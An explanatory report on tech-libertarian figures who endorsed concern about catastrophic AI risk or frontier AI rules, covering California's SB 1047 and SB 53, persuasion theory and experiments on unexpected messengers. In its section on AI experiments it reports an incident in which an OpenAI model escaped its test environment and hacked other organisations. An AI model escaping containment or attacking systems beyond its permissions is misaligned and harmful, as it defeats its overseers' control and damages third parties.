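# Tech-libertarians who endorsed concern about catastrophic AI risk or rules for frontier AI, and how free-market audiences responded

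## Who the messengers are, what they endorsed and whom they might persuade

Since 2023, a number of technology founders, investors and writers known for opposing government regulation have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and several have asked governments for rules to prevent one. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and founder of the AI company xAI, endorsed a California safety bill in 2024. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for developing defensive technology faster than technology that favours attack. Dean Ball, a policy writer, opposed the California bill but later supported rules on catastrophic risk. Some libertarian writers in the rationalist community, a group centred on the website LessWrong that discussed AI risk early, have also asked for government action.

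Catastrophic risk means the chance of mass death or very large damage from AI, either because people misuse it or lose control of it. Extinction risk, the chance that AI ends humanity, is narrower, and a person can take catastrophic risk seriously while thinking extinction is far-fetched. The rules at issue mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Campaigners for AI rules saw an opportunity in these people. A reader who distrusts regulators may dismiss a Democratic senator's warning as a taste for big government, but that is harder to do when the same warning comes from Musk or Buterin. Researchers call speakers counter-stereotypical when they take a position you would not expect from their group, ideology or interests. A plainer term is "unexpected messengers". Critics replied that some of the messengers have money in AI, and that a firm can profit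 from a rule that hurts its rivals more than it hurts the firm.

A free-market audience may respond to such a messenger by changing its mind, dismissing the messenger as self-interested, or rebutting the argument itself. The audience remains opposed in the last two cases, so distinguishing them requires reading what opponents wrote as well as counting supporters and opponents.

### Who counts as a tech-libertarian messenger

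Support for regulation appears to be unusual among technology founders. In February 2017 Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed founders and chief executives of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, and received 691 replies, a 16% response rate. On most subjects the founders held liberal Democratic views. Some 75% had supported Hillary Clinton, and 82% wanted universal health care even if it meant higher taxes. But on regulation they resembled Republican donors, with 82% saying it was too hard to fire workers and 70% saying the government should not regulate Uber as strictly as taxis. On a scale of support for regulation from 0 to 1, they scored 0.15 below ordinary Republican voters.

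Self-interest explains some of this, though apparently not all. In an interview in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020), Malhotra described an experiment that asked one group of respondents whether Uber may raise fares when demand is high, and another whether florists may raise prices on Mother's Day. Ordinary people split about evenly on both questions. Nearly all the founders approved of both, although they had nothing to gain from higher flower prices. The survey is old and did not cover AI catastrophe, but it suggests that a founder who asks for safety rules is usually going against a principle his peers hold, as well as his industry's wishes.

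The same survey is a warning against treating every founder as a libertarian. Only 23.5% agreed that government should do nothing except provide national defence and police protection, against 68.4% of Republican donors. Working in technology is therefore not enough, and each person needs a record of their own. A tech-libertarian messenger, then, is someone who meets two conditions:

1. They had a public record of favouring free markets and distrusting state control before they spoke up about AI.
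2. They have publicly endorsed either the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk or a specific rule to reduce it.

Both conditions include the word "public" because an endorsement can surprise only people who know the speaker's earlier views. The first condition also excludes many prominent supporters of AI rules. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited researchers in the field, backed the California bill, but they spoke as experts, and free-market readers had not counted them as allies.

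Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, are borderline cases. Both have warned about AI and asked for some form of regulation, but neither has a libertarian record. Their position is unexpected, if at all, because companies seldom ask for limits on their own products, and critics doubt them on this point. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release. The libertarian magazine Reason called the plan anticompetitive the same day, in *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026). Amodei is useful mainly for comparison, since his case shows how a free-market outlet treats a messenger who hasn't already earned its trust.

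### SB 1047 and SB 53

Most of these people had to take a position on one specific rule, California's Senate Bill 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024.

The bill would have covered very few companies. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered companies that further trained such a model, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar minimums would have changed only with inflation.

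The bill targeted "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also meant harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of similar severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere.

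Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, which matters for companies that let the public download their models. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

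The bill would have let the Attorney General sue developers who broke its rules. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million minimum, those limits come to $10 million and $30 million. A court could also have awarded damages and issued orders. It would have considered whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of other developers of similar models. The bill did not set up a licensing system, so developers would not have needed official approval to release a model.

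Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that size and cost were the wrong test because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and held even the most basic functions of a large model to strict standards. He did worry that the bill would harm innovation, but his was hardly a libertarian's case against regulation, since a law that met his objections might well have covered more companies. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

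Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the law builds on a report from experts he had convened. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the law imposes no shutdown duty and requires no yearly outside audit.

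### Accepting the risk, backing a voluntary measure, backing a law

The dispute over SB 1047 showed that people can accept part of the case for AI rules and reject the rest. They may endorse the claim that the risk is real, a voluntary or industry-run measure such as a company's own safety policy, or a binding law. Newsom vetoed the bill even though he accepted the risk, and in his veto message he flatly disagreed with anyone who thinks there is no problem to solve. OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments, but Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that it urged him to veto the bill, arguing that regulation should come from the federal government.

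For a libertarian, voluntary restraint is the alternative to law, and the more of it there is, the weaker the state's justification for intervening. Supporting voluntary measures is therefore not a step towards supporting a law. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) made this point in its headline. Wiener had drawn the opposite conclusion two years earlier, arguing that nobody can enforce voluntary commitments and that they rarely turn out well for the public. Some schemes combine voluntary participation with a role for the state. A later California law, SB 813, creates a framework for state-approved independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, but developers need not use them. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark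 Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary.

Believing in the risk also doesn't commit a person to supporting regulation. Someone may think AI could kill millions and still expect officials to regulate it badly, fear a government that controls frontier models more than the models themselves, or expect regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms shape the rules to their own benefit. A person who thinks catastrophe unlikely might still support a disclosure law like SB 53 because it costs little and would bring evidence to light if they turned out to be wrong.

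A binding law can let courts make a company pay after it has done harm, or let officials stop the company beforehand, so it matters which kind a messenger endorsed. Someone who distrusts officials has an obvious reason to prefer the courts. SB 1047 relied on a duty of reasonable care, backed by lawsuits. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei expressly rejects the view that liability is enough, and his proposal would let the government block a release and even training inside the company. Endorsing SB 1047 therefore does not mean endorsing Amodei's proposal, and signing a general warning about AI does not commit someone to supporting any law.

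### The free-market audience

"Free-market audience" here means readers, voters, analysts and investors who start out opposed to government regulation. These groups differ considerably in what they know and what they stand to lose, so evidence that would show a change of opinion in one group may be useless for judging another.

Libertarian outlets and think tanks are the easiest audiences to observe because they publish their reasons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gives a fair idea of where they stood in autumn 2026. In September, Huddleston (2026) disputed the claim of catastrophe in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* and argued that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. In November, Londono (2026) saw room for "sensible, light-touch regulation" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI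 Policy*. This is weak evidence that Cato's position had softened, because Londono attributed the opening to a new Congress eager to regulate and a president likely to veto anything heavy-handed. To count as persuaded, an analyst or outlet would have to do more than quote Musk. It would have to accept a risk it had earlier denied or back a rule it had earlier opposed, with some sign that the messenger contributed to the change.

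The letters that technology founders and investors sign, the bills they support and the campaigns they pay for matter more than what they say. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm a16z, raised concerns about SB 1047, Quartz reported in August 2024. A public reversal by investors like these would be strong evidence. Smaller shifts are hard to interpret because this group has money at stake and bargains over the wording of bills. Quartz also reported that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dropped its opposition to SB 1047 after an amendment to a provision on data transparency. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it had recommended changes to the text. The changes to the bill could explain both cases without an unexpected messenger.

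Voters who call themselves libertarian, or who simply dislike regulation, are the largest group and the hardest to characterize. In the 2017 survey, 62.5% of Republicans among the general public agreed that government should provide only defence and policing, but so did 43.8% of Democrats, many of whom presumably also support programs such as Medicare. Agreement with the principle is therefore a poor guide to what people think of a particular rule. Brice cited a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which nearly 80% of voters nationally supported SB 1047. That majority very probably includes many people who dislike regulation in general, and they may have supported the bill without any tech-libertarian's influence. High support among Republicans or libertarians would therefore prove little about the messengers' effect. Better evidence would come from comparing similar voters who had read the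 same proposal, only some of whom had been told that a person like Musk backed it.

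## Why an unexpected messenger can persuade, and what experiments have found

When somebody endorses a claim, a sensible listener asks how likely that person would be to endorse it if it were false. A senator who votes for most regulation would probably support an AI safety bill whether or not AI was dangerous, so the listener learns little about AI from his vote. If a libertarian founder supports the bill, something must have outweighed his usual objections, possibly a real danger.

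In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken argued that listeners start with a guess about the speaker's bias. They may suspect that his background has given him a one-sided view of the facts, or that he will tell his audience what it wants to hear. They can attribute what he says to that bias if they expected it, but if he says the opposite, the likelier explanation is that he is responding to the facts. In their experiment, students read a politician's speech siding with environmentalists against a company polluting a river. Students who believed that he had ties to business, or was addressing a pro-business crowd, thought him less biased and were more readily persuaded.

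The political scientist Randall Calvert reached a related conclusion in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). He imagined a decision-maker who must choose between two options and can consult an adviser with known leanings. A decision-maker who already leans towards one option may do better with an adviser who leans the same way than with a neutral one, because that adviser will recommend the other option only when the case for it is very strong, and only a very strong case would change the decision. By this reasoning, a reader who dislikes regulation has a good reason to follow libertarian writers rather than neutral ones, and to take notice on the rare occasion when one of them wants a rule.

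The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi applied similar reasoning to politicians in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). Richard Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, but he visited communist China as president in 1972. In their model, a politician knows more than voters about what circumstances require, and voters are unsure of his personal tastes. When a dove proposes friendlier relations with an enemy, voters can't tell whether circumstances call for it or he simply likes the idea. When a hawk proposes it, voters conclude that circumstances must call for it, because they wouldn't expect him to like the idea. The hawk has this advantage only when proposing large departures from existing policy. By this logic, a libertarian's support should help campaigners for SB 1047 more than campaigners for a mild disclosure law like SB 53.

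In these theories, listeners draw inferences from evidence, but an endorsement can also work through loyalty. Information about who supports a position, which researchers call a cue, is a convenient shortcut, and many people follow their own party's leaders without asking whether the leader's position is surprising. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because the unexpected messengers in most experiments are Republicans speaking to Republicans. But if listeners are reasoning about evidence, a Republican who says something surprising should persuade Democrats as well, whereas if they are being loyal, he should persuade mainly Republicans, whether or not his position surprises them.

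### A worked example in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives an idea of how much an endorsement could matter. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

A free-market reader gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk. He thinks a libertarian would endorse a safety rule with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. Then a libertarian does endorse one. Either the claim was true and the libertarian endorsed the rule, which had a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or the claim was false and he endorsed it anyway, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The reader's new belief is the share of the total that comes from the claim being true:

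0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04) ≈ 0.71

One endorsement raised the reader's belief from 20% to about 71%. If the libertarian had declined to endorse the rule, that belief would have fallen only to about 12%, because libertarians usually decline. The example illustrates Calvert's point that an unexpected response carries most of the information.

Now suppose the reader thinks it 50% likely that the endorser profits from the rule, and that an endorser who profits would support it with probability 0.8 whatever the truth. Free-market readers have a ready-made name for this suspicion in "bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase for a coalition of moral campaigners and firms that stand to gain. The chance of an endorsement is now an average of the two cases. If the claim is true it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and if the claim is false it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425. The reader's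 belief becomes:

(0.2 × 0.65) / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.425) = 0.13 / 0.47 ≈ 0.28

So he moves only from 20% to 28%. The table also includes a senator who likes regulation and a libertarian whom the reader suspects only slightly.

| Endorser, as the reader sees him | Chance he endorses if the claim is true | Chance he endorses if it is false | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator who supports most regulation | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% |
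| Libertarian with nothing to gain | 0.50 | 0.05 | 71% |
| Libertarian, 10% likely to profit | 0.53 | 0.125 | 51% |
| Libertarian, 50% likely to profit | 0.65 | 0.425 | 28% |

Even a little suspicion that the libertarian profits makes his endorsement much less persuasive. A 10% suspicion removes about two-fifths of the rise, and at 50% he is hardly more use to campaigners than the senator. At that level, the reader also learns more about the libertarian than about AI. Of the 0.47 chance of an endorsement, 0.40 came from the case in which he profits, so the reader should now think it 85% likely that he does.

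The reader may decide that the libertarian has drifted left, wants to please new friends, or was never much of a libertarian. Like a financial motive, each of these explanations would make an endorsement likely whether or not AI is dangerous.

An unexpected endorsement is also weaker evidence if campaigners went looking for it. If AI is not dangerous, each libertarian in the example still has a 5% chance of endorsing the rule, so if campaigners ask twenty who decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will endorse it. A reader who knows only that campaigners asked twenty and found at least one endorser should raise his belief that AI is dangerous from 20% to 28%, the same as if he had suspected a profit motive. If he also learns that the other nineteen refused, his belief should fall almost to zero.

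All this concerns only what a listener can infer from the fact that someone endorsed a view. A messenger may also persuade by giving reasons, which a listener can check without trusting the messenger.

### Republicans who accept climate science

Researchers have tested the idea most directly on climate change, where American opinion divides by party and a Republican politician who accepts the science is somewhat surprising. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs published one such experiment in 2018. It had 1,341 participants according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, or 1,338 according to the two researchers' own account in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog.

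In an experiment by Benegal and Scruggs, participants read a short article in which a Republican politician denied or challenged the scientific consensus on climate change. For all but one group, the article ended with a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the correction when it came from a Republican. The difference was largest on whether climate change is a serious problem, where the Republican's correction had up to 15 percent more influence than the scientists'. Democrats also agreed more with climate science when a Republican defended it. Party loyalty doesn't easily explain that result, which fits the idea that people treat a surprising statement as evidence. Benegal and Scruggs suggested that a Republican's defense of climate science persuades people because it is rare and can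 be politically risky. They pointed to Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost his primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

The evidence on Republicans is weaker than the total sample size suggests. Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, so roughly 70 of them saw each version of the article. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

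Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, tested a wider range of messengers. In July 2018 they recruited 1,850 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read an appeal for cutting greenhouse gases that stressed either environmental damage or national security. They attributed the appeal to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no one, making ten versions. Each appeal used the same arguments for every messenger, so a difference between two groups who read the same appeal should be due to the messenger.

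Republican leaders influenced Republican participants. Compared with Republicans who read the environmental appeal without a source, those who read it under the leaders' names saw climate change as a greater environmental threat (p = 0.03) and were more willing to accept that scientists agree about its cause (p = 0.04). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the messenger had no effect. When the leaders made the national security appeal, Republicans' belief that politics drives climate research fell by nearly a point on a seven-point scale. When Democratic leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans became more convinced that climate change is a hoax. Across the whole sample, attributing an appeal to climate scientists either made no difference or made it less persuasive.

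With ten versions of the appeal and seven questions, the researchers made dozens of comparisons. A few of those will look significant by luck, so no single result should be given too much weight. The result most relevant to AI rules was also among the weaker ones. Republicans' support for laws promoting clean energy rose when Republican leaders made the environmental appeal, but the p-value was 0.09, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

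Bolsen and colleagues suggested that a surprising messenger may draw attention to the message, may seem honest because the messenger has something to lose by speaking out, or may relieve partisans of the need to defend their side. They could not tell which of these explained the effect, and they left the question of how long it lasts to later research.

People in a survey experiment have agreed to read what the researchers give them. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on people browsing the web, in a field experiment that The Journalist's Resource describes. They randomly divided the zip codes of two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, into two groups. For a month in the summer of 2019, they showed online videos about climate change in only one group. They surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards,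 of whom 540 were Republicans.

After the campaign, 40% of Republicans in the zip codes with the videos said global warming was real, against 33% elsewhere. The share who said humans cause it was 29%, against 19% elsewhere, and the share who said it will harm future generations was 41%, against 25%. These are large effects for advertising, and they followed an average of about seven videos per person. But the researchers had good reason to think these conservatives were persuadable, because the campaign, according to Grist, used models to aim its advertisements at conservatives with middle-of-the-range views on climate.

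One of the four speakers in the videos was Jerry Taylor, president of the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank. He is probably the closest to a libertarian messenger in any of these experiments, since he worked for many years at the Cato Institute as a climate sceptic before changing his mind. The results don't separate his effect from that of the other three speakers, who were a retired Air Force general, an evangelical Christian academic and Bob Inglis, the congressman who lost his seat. The comparison group saw no climate videos, so we can't tell whether the same facts from an ordinary scientist would have worked as well. We also don't know whether the change lasted, because the experiment didn't follow people for long enough.

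### Donald Trump recommending a vaccine

Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured what people did, which is harder to change than an opinion on a questionnaire. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 on YouTube advertisements showing a 27-second compilation of news clips in which Trump recommended the COVID-19 vaccine. Republicans made up 60% of unvaccinated adults at the time, and a recommendation from Trump, with footage from Fox News, contradicted what many of them had come to expect from their own side.

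The researchers randomly chose which counties with low vaccination rates would see the ads, then compared official vaccination counts. They estimated that the campaign added an average of 103 first doses in each of its 1,014 counties, or about 104,000 in total. At roughly one vaccination per dollar, that would be remarkably cheap, but the estimate is very uncertain. Its one-tailed p-value was 0.097, and a conventional two-tailed test, which allows for the ads putting people off, would double that. When the researchers looked at vaccination rates and gave larger counties more weight, the effect was no longer significant even at the 10% level.

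The effect built up slowly, peaked about two weeks after the campaign ended and then declined, though the later estimates were too noisy to conclude much from. It was stronger in counties where Trump's share of the vote was below 69.4%, the median for the sample. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people in strongly conservative areas faced pressure to refuse the vaccine, and note that even crowds at Trump's own events booed when he recommended it.

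The researchers acknowledge that the campaign may have worked simply because the advertisement was good. They did not test the same campaign with a doctor in Trump's place. They report 2021 surveys in which about 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice on the vaccine, compared with 11% to 16% for the scientific community. Given that trust, loyalty to Trump could explain the result even if his endorsement did not surprise viewers.

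Other trials compared Trump directly with experts, and their results don't agree. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of an expert giving facts, or neither. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a randomised trial on people who were still unvaccinated in April 2021, reports only mixed evidence that Trump is especially effective with conservatives. It attributes the difference from some earlier, more favourable studies to timing, because those studies asked about a hypothetical vaccine in the summer of 2020, before political argument had hardened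 people's attitudes. But Robertson and colleagues used clips from the spring of 2021, so timing probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

### Sources that make no difference or do harm

If persuasion depends on trust in the speaker, raising that trust should make the same argument more persuasive. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, tested this with an invented news outlet, so they could change its reputation without changing its politics. Their survey experiment ran in three waves in the autumn of 2020, with 2,497 Americans at the start and 1,635 at the end. Some participants were told that the outlet had won an award for independent journalism and met every standard of a media watchdog. Others were told that it had won a mock prize for bad journalism and broke basic standards. A control group saw only its name and logo. Everyone then read articles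 under the outlet's name.

About six days after participants last received information about the outlet, its reputation still affected their trust, at roughly half the original strength. But greater trust did not reliably make the outlet more persuasive. One article argued for short-time work, a scheme in which companies cut hours and the state makes up part of the lost wages. Americans had no settled party positions on it, and the outlet's reputation did not significantly change how much the article persuaded them.

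Reputation mattered more on gun rights and tariffs. Without information about the outlet, the article defending gun rights moved readers slightly away from its position. When the outlet had a good reputation, the article moved them 0.34 points towards its position, though this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for readers' characteristics. The result for an article in favour of tariffs was similar and held up better. But a bad reputation also seemed to make that article more persuasive, so it is doubtful that credibility was responsible.

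If anything, the experiment found that messengers matter less before the parties have taken sides. Theories of persuasion often predict the opposite, since people who care little about an issue should rely more on shortcuts. The experiment tested a publication's reputation rather than a surprising person, so it didn't directly measure the value of surprise. Still, it gives no evidence that a credible name will easily win support for an unfamiliar policy.

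A messenger can also make an argument less persuasive. Nai (2020), in *The Trump Paradox*, studied 199 University of Amsterdam students who disliked Trump. He asked whether their country should slow its economy to reduce global warming, gave them an argument against their answer, and asked again. Before the second question, some students saw an invented tweet in which Trump agreed with the argument, and others saw one in which he disagreed.

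Among students who had favoured a slowdown, Trump's agreement weakened the argument against it. The difference from the control group was 0.95 standard deviations, which is very large for a single tweet. Among students who had opposed a slowdown, the difference was about half as large and significant only at the 10% level. A tweet in which Trump rejected the argument had no significant effect in either group. The students were mostly young women at one European university, and Nai measured their opinions only once after the tweet. Still, advertising the support of a divisive figure like Musk might win over some libertarians while putting off people who dislike him.

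None of these experiments tested the accusation that free-market critics make against AI company founders, that the messenger is biased. In the closest experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and warned participants argued back more. That reduction is far smaller than in the Bayes example, where an even chance of a profit motive removed about 85% of the rise in belief. The difference makes sense if a chatbot persuades mostly by its arguments, which people can assess even when they distrust it. By the same reasoning, the accusation should weaken a founder's influence more if he only endorses a bill than if he explains at length why he changed his mind.

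### Experiments and surveys on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested the same warning of AI catastrophe, or the same proposal for frontier AI, attributed to different people, including a tech-libertarian. None appears to report libertarians' reactions separately, either. The existing evidence is weaker, but some of it involves Musk.

The most relevant test comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran a round in late July 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risk because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did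 not.

For a second round in August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the change had a sizable effect, and that risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

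This is evidence against the hope that Musk's name would reach conservatives, but it is not conclusive. Engagious gives no sample size and did not assign people at random to the two scripts. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction. It presented the three men together, and only Musk is a tech-libertarian in the relevant sense. The findings don't show whether conservatives discounted all three as businessmen with an interest, disliked one of them, or found warnings about the future less convincing than an event.

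In the first round of the same research, participants supported six specific measures, such as government testing of AI systems and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as a general idea but were more receptive to the particular rules. Campaigners who propose well-chosen measures may therefore not need a libertarian to vouch for the danger.

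Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) offers some evidence on why Musk in particular might fail to persuade. In March and April, it put open-ended questions about AI to 1,087 adults, who answered aloud. One question quoted Musk's statements that AI is an existential risk and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether they trusted him to manage that risk. The warning itself resonated with many, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several people mentioned, unprompted, the contradiction between warning about AI and building it. Respondents' opinions of Grok, his company's chatbot, likewise depended more on how they already felt about him than on the product. But everyone heard the same quotation, so the survey can't compare Musk with another messenger. It also asked whether people trusted him to manage the danger, not whether they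 believed it exists, and someone could reasonably answer "no" because they took the warning seriously.

Other studies changed both the speaker and the message, so they can't isolate the effect of either. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* draws on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, who agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the Pope said that AI must serve the human good, Hawley called it a threat, and Andreessen said it might be one of the best things people have ever made. Voters who had never heard of any of them might have ranked the statements the same way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a design with the same problem. AI experts read a randomly chosen passage, either an ordinary news article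 or a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and each warning made a different argument.

Evidence on the theme of the message is also discouraging. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tested messages about several AI risks on 1,063 people. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) adds that there is little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures, including the widely reported 2023 statement on extinction risk, have increased public interest in regulating AI. A libertarian who warns of catastrophe is therefore using a message that most people respond to weakly, whoever delivers it.

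Founders are also not the obvious people to ask about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed American adults about whom they trust for guidance on the subject. Respondents named sources that included researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. The survey covered the general public, and free-market readers might well name different sources and trust international bodies less.

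### From climate and vaccines to AI

The basic pattern from climate probably carries over. People consider who is speaking, and a speaker from their own side can sometimes get a hearing for a claim they would reject from an opponent. But the messengers in the climate and vaccine experiments shared a party with the audience and had no business stake in the outcome, and tech-libertarians mostly lack both advantages. Trump had a reputation to protect, since his administration had sponsored the vaccines, but he did not own a company that made them. Musk owns an AI company, and a rule for frontier AI would affect both his firm and its rivals. In the Bayes example, the experiments mostly tested the case in the second row of the table, and Musk's audience may be closer to the fourth. Writers and founders with no AI business should have an easier time persuading, because they lack that stake.

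Party loyalty may account for much of the measured effects. Trump led the party whose voters Larsen and colleagues wanted to reach, but no tech-libertarian leads a party, and many voters have probably never heard of Buterin or Ball. Their natural audience is people who share their ideas, and experiments that sort participants into Republicans and Democrats do not show how those people respond. A libertarian may feel no more loyalty to another libertarian than to anyone else.

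The parties have also taken sides less on AI than on climate. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Republicans, Democrats and independents were about equally likely to see AI as at least somewhat risky for society (84% to 87% of each group). A Republican or libertarian who warns about AI therefore isn't breaking with a party line, and is less surprising than one who warns about climate change. Their support for regulation is more surprising. But opinions of AI companies are already dividing by party. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, while two years earlier the gap was one point.

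Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how state legislators handled AI between 2019 and 2022 and found broad cooperation while neither party had a settled position. They credit this partly to academics, whom both parties regarded as credible. They argue that technology executives, by contrast, can provoke the other side into organising against a proposal. Their argument is about legislators and is not an experimental result, but it suggests that a famous founder may make a nonpartisan issue partisan, a risk the climate experiments could not reveal.

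AI campaigners also ask more of people than the experimenters did. Accepting that the climate is warming means accepting what most scientists already say, and anyone can get vaccinated without forcing others to. A frontier AI law compels companies to act because of a danger that experts still disagree about. Among Republicans, Bolsen and colleagues found firmer results for beliefs about the climate than for support for laws, and libertarians should resist laws more than the average Republican does. The people who moved most in the field experiments were also not the most committed. Goldberg and colleagues aimed at conservatives in the middle, and Trump's advertisements worked better where his support was less overwhelming. Analysts at libertarian think tanks, who write about regulation for a living and can answer an argument at length, are very far from that middle.

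A survey scale also can't show whether participants who didn't change their views had dismissed the messenger or rejected the argument. Bolsen and colleagues came closest to separating the two when they asked whether politics drives climate research. An experiment on AI could do the same by giving self-described libertarians the same proposal attributed to different people, including a libertarian who owns an AI company and one who doesn't, and asking them to explain their answers in their own words. Until someone runs such an experiment, the best substitute is what free-market writers, investors and politicians said when Musk and the others spoke up.

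## The open letters of 2023 and 2025 and their Silicon Valley signers

The first endorsements to reach a wide public were signatures. Between March 2023 and October 2025, two American nonprofits collected names for three short texts about the dangers of advanced AI. Readers learn less from a signature than from an essay, because signing takes a minute and signers don't have to explain their reasons. But the lists are public, so anyone can check who signed and how many signers had a record that would surprise a free-market audience.

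### The pause letter, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, in mid-March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write common safety rules, and independent experts would check compliance. Buterin had given the institute a fortune in cryptocurrency in 2021.

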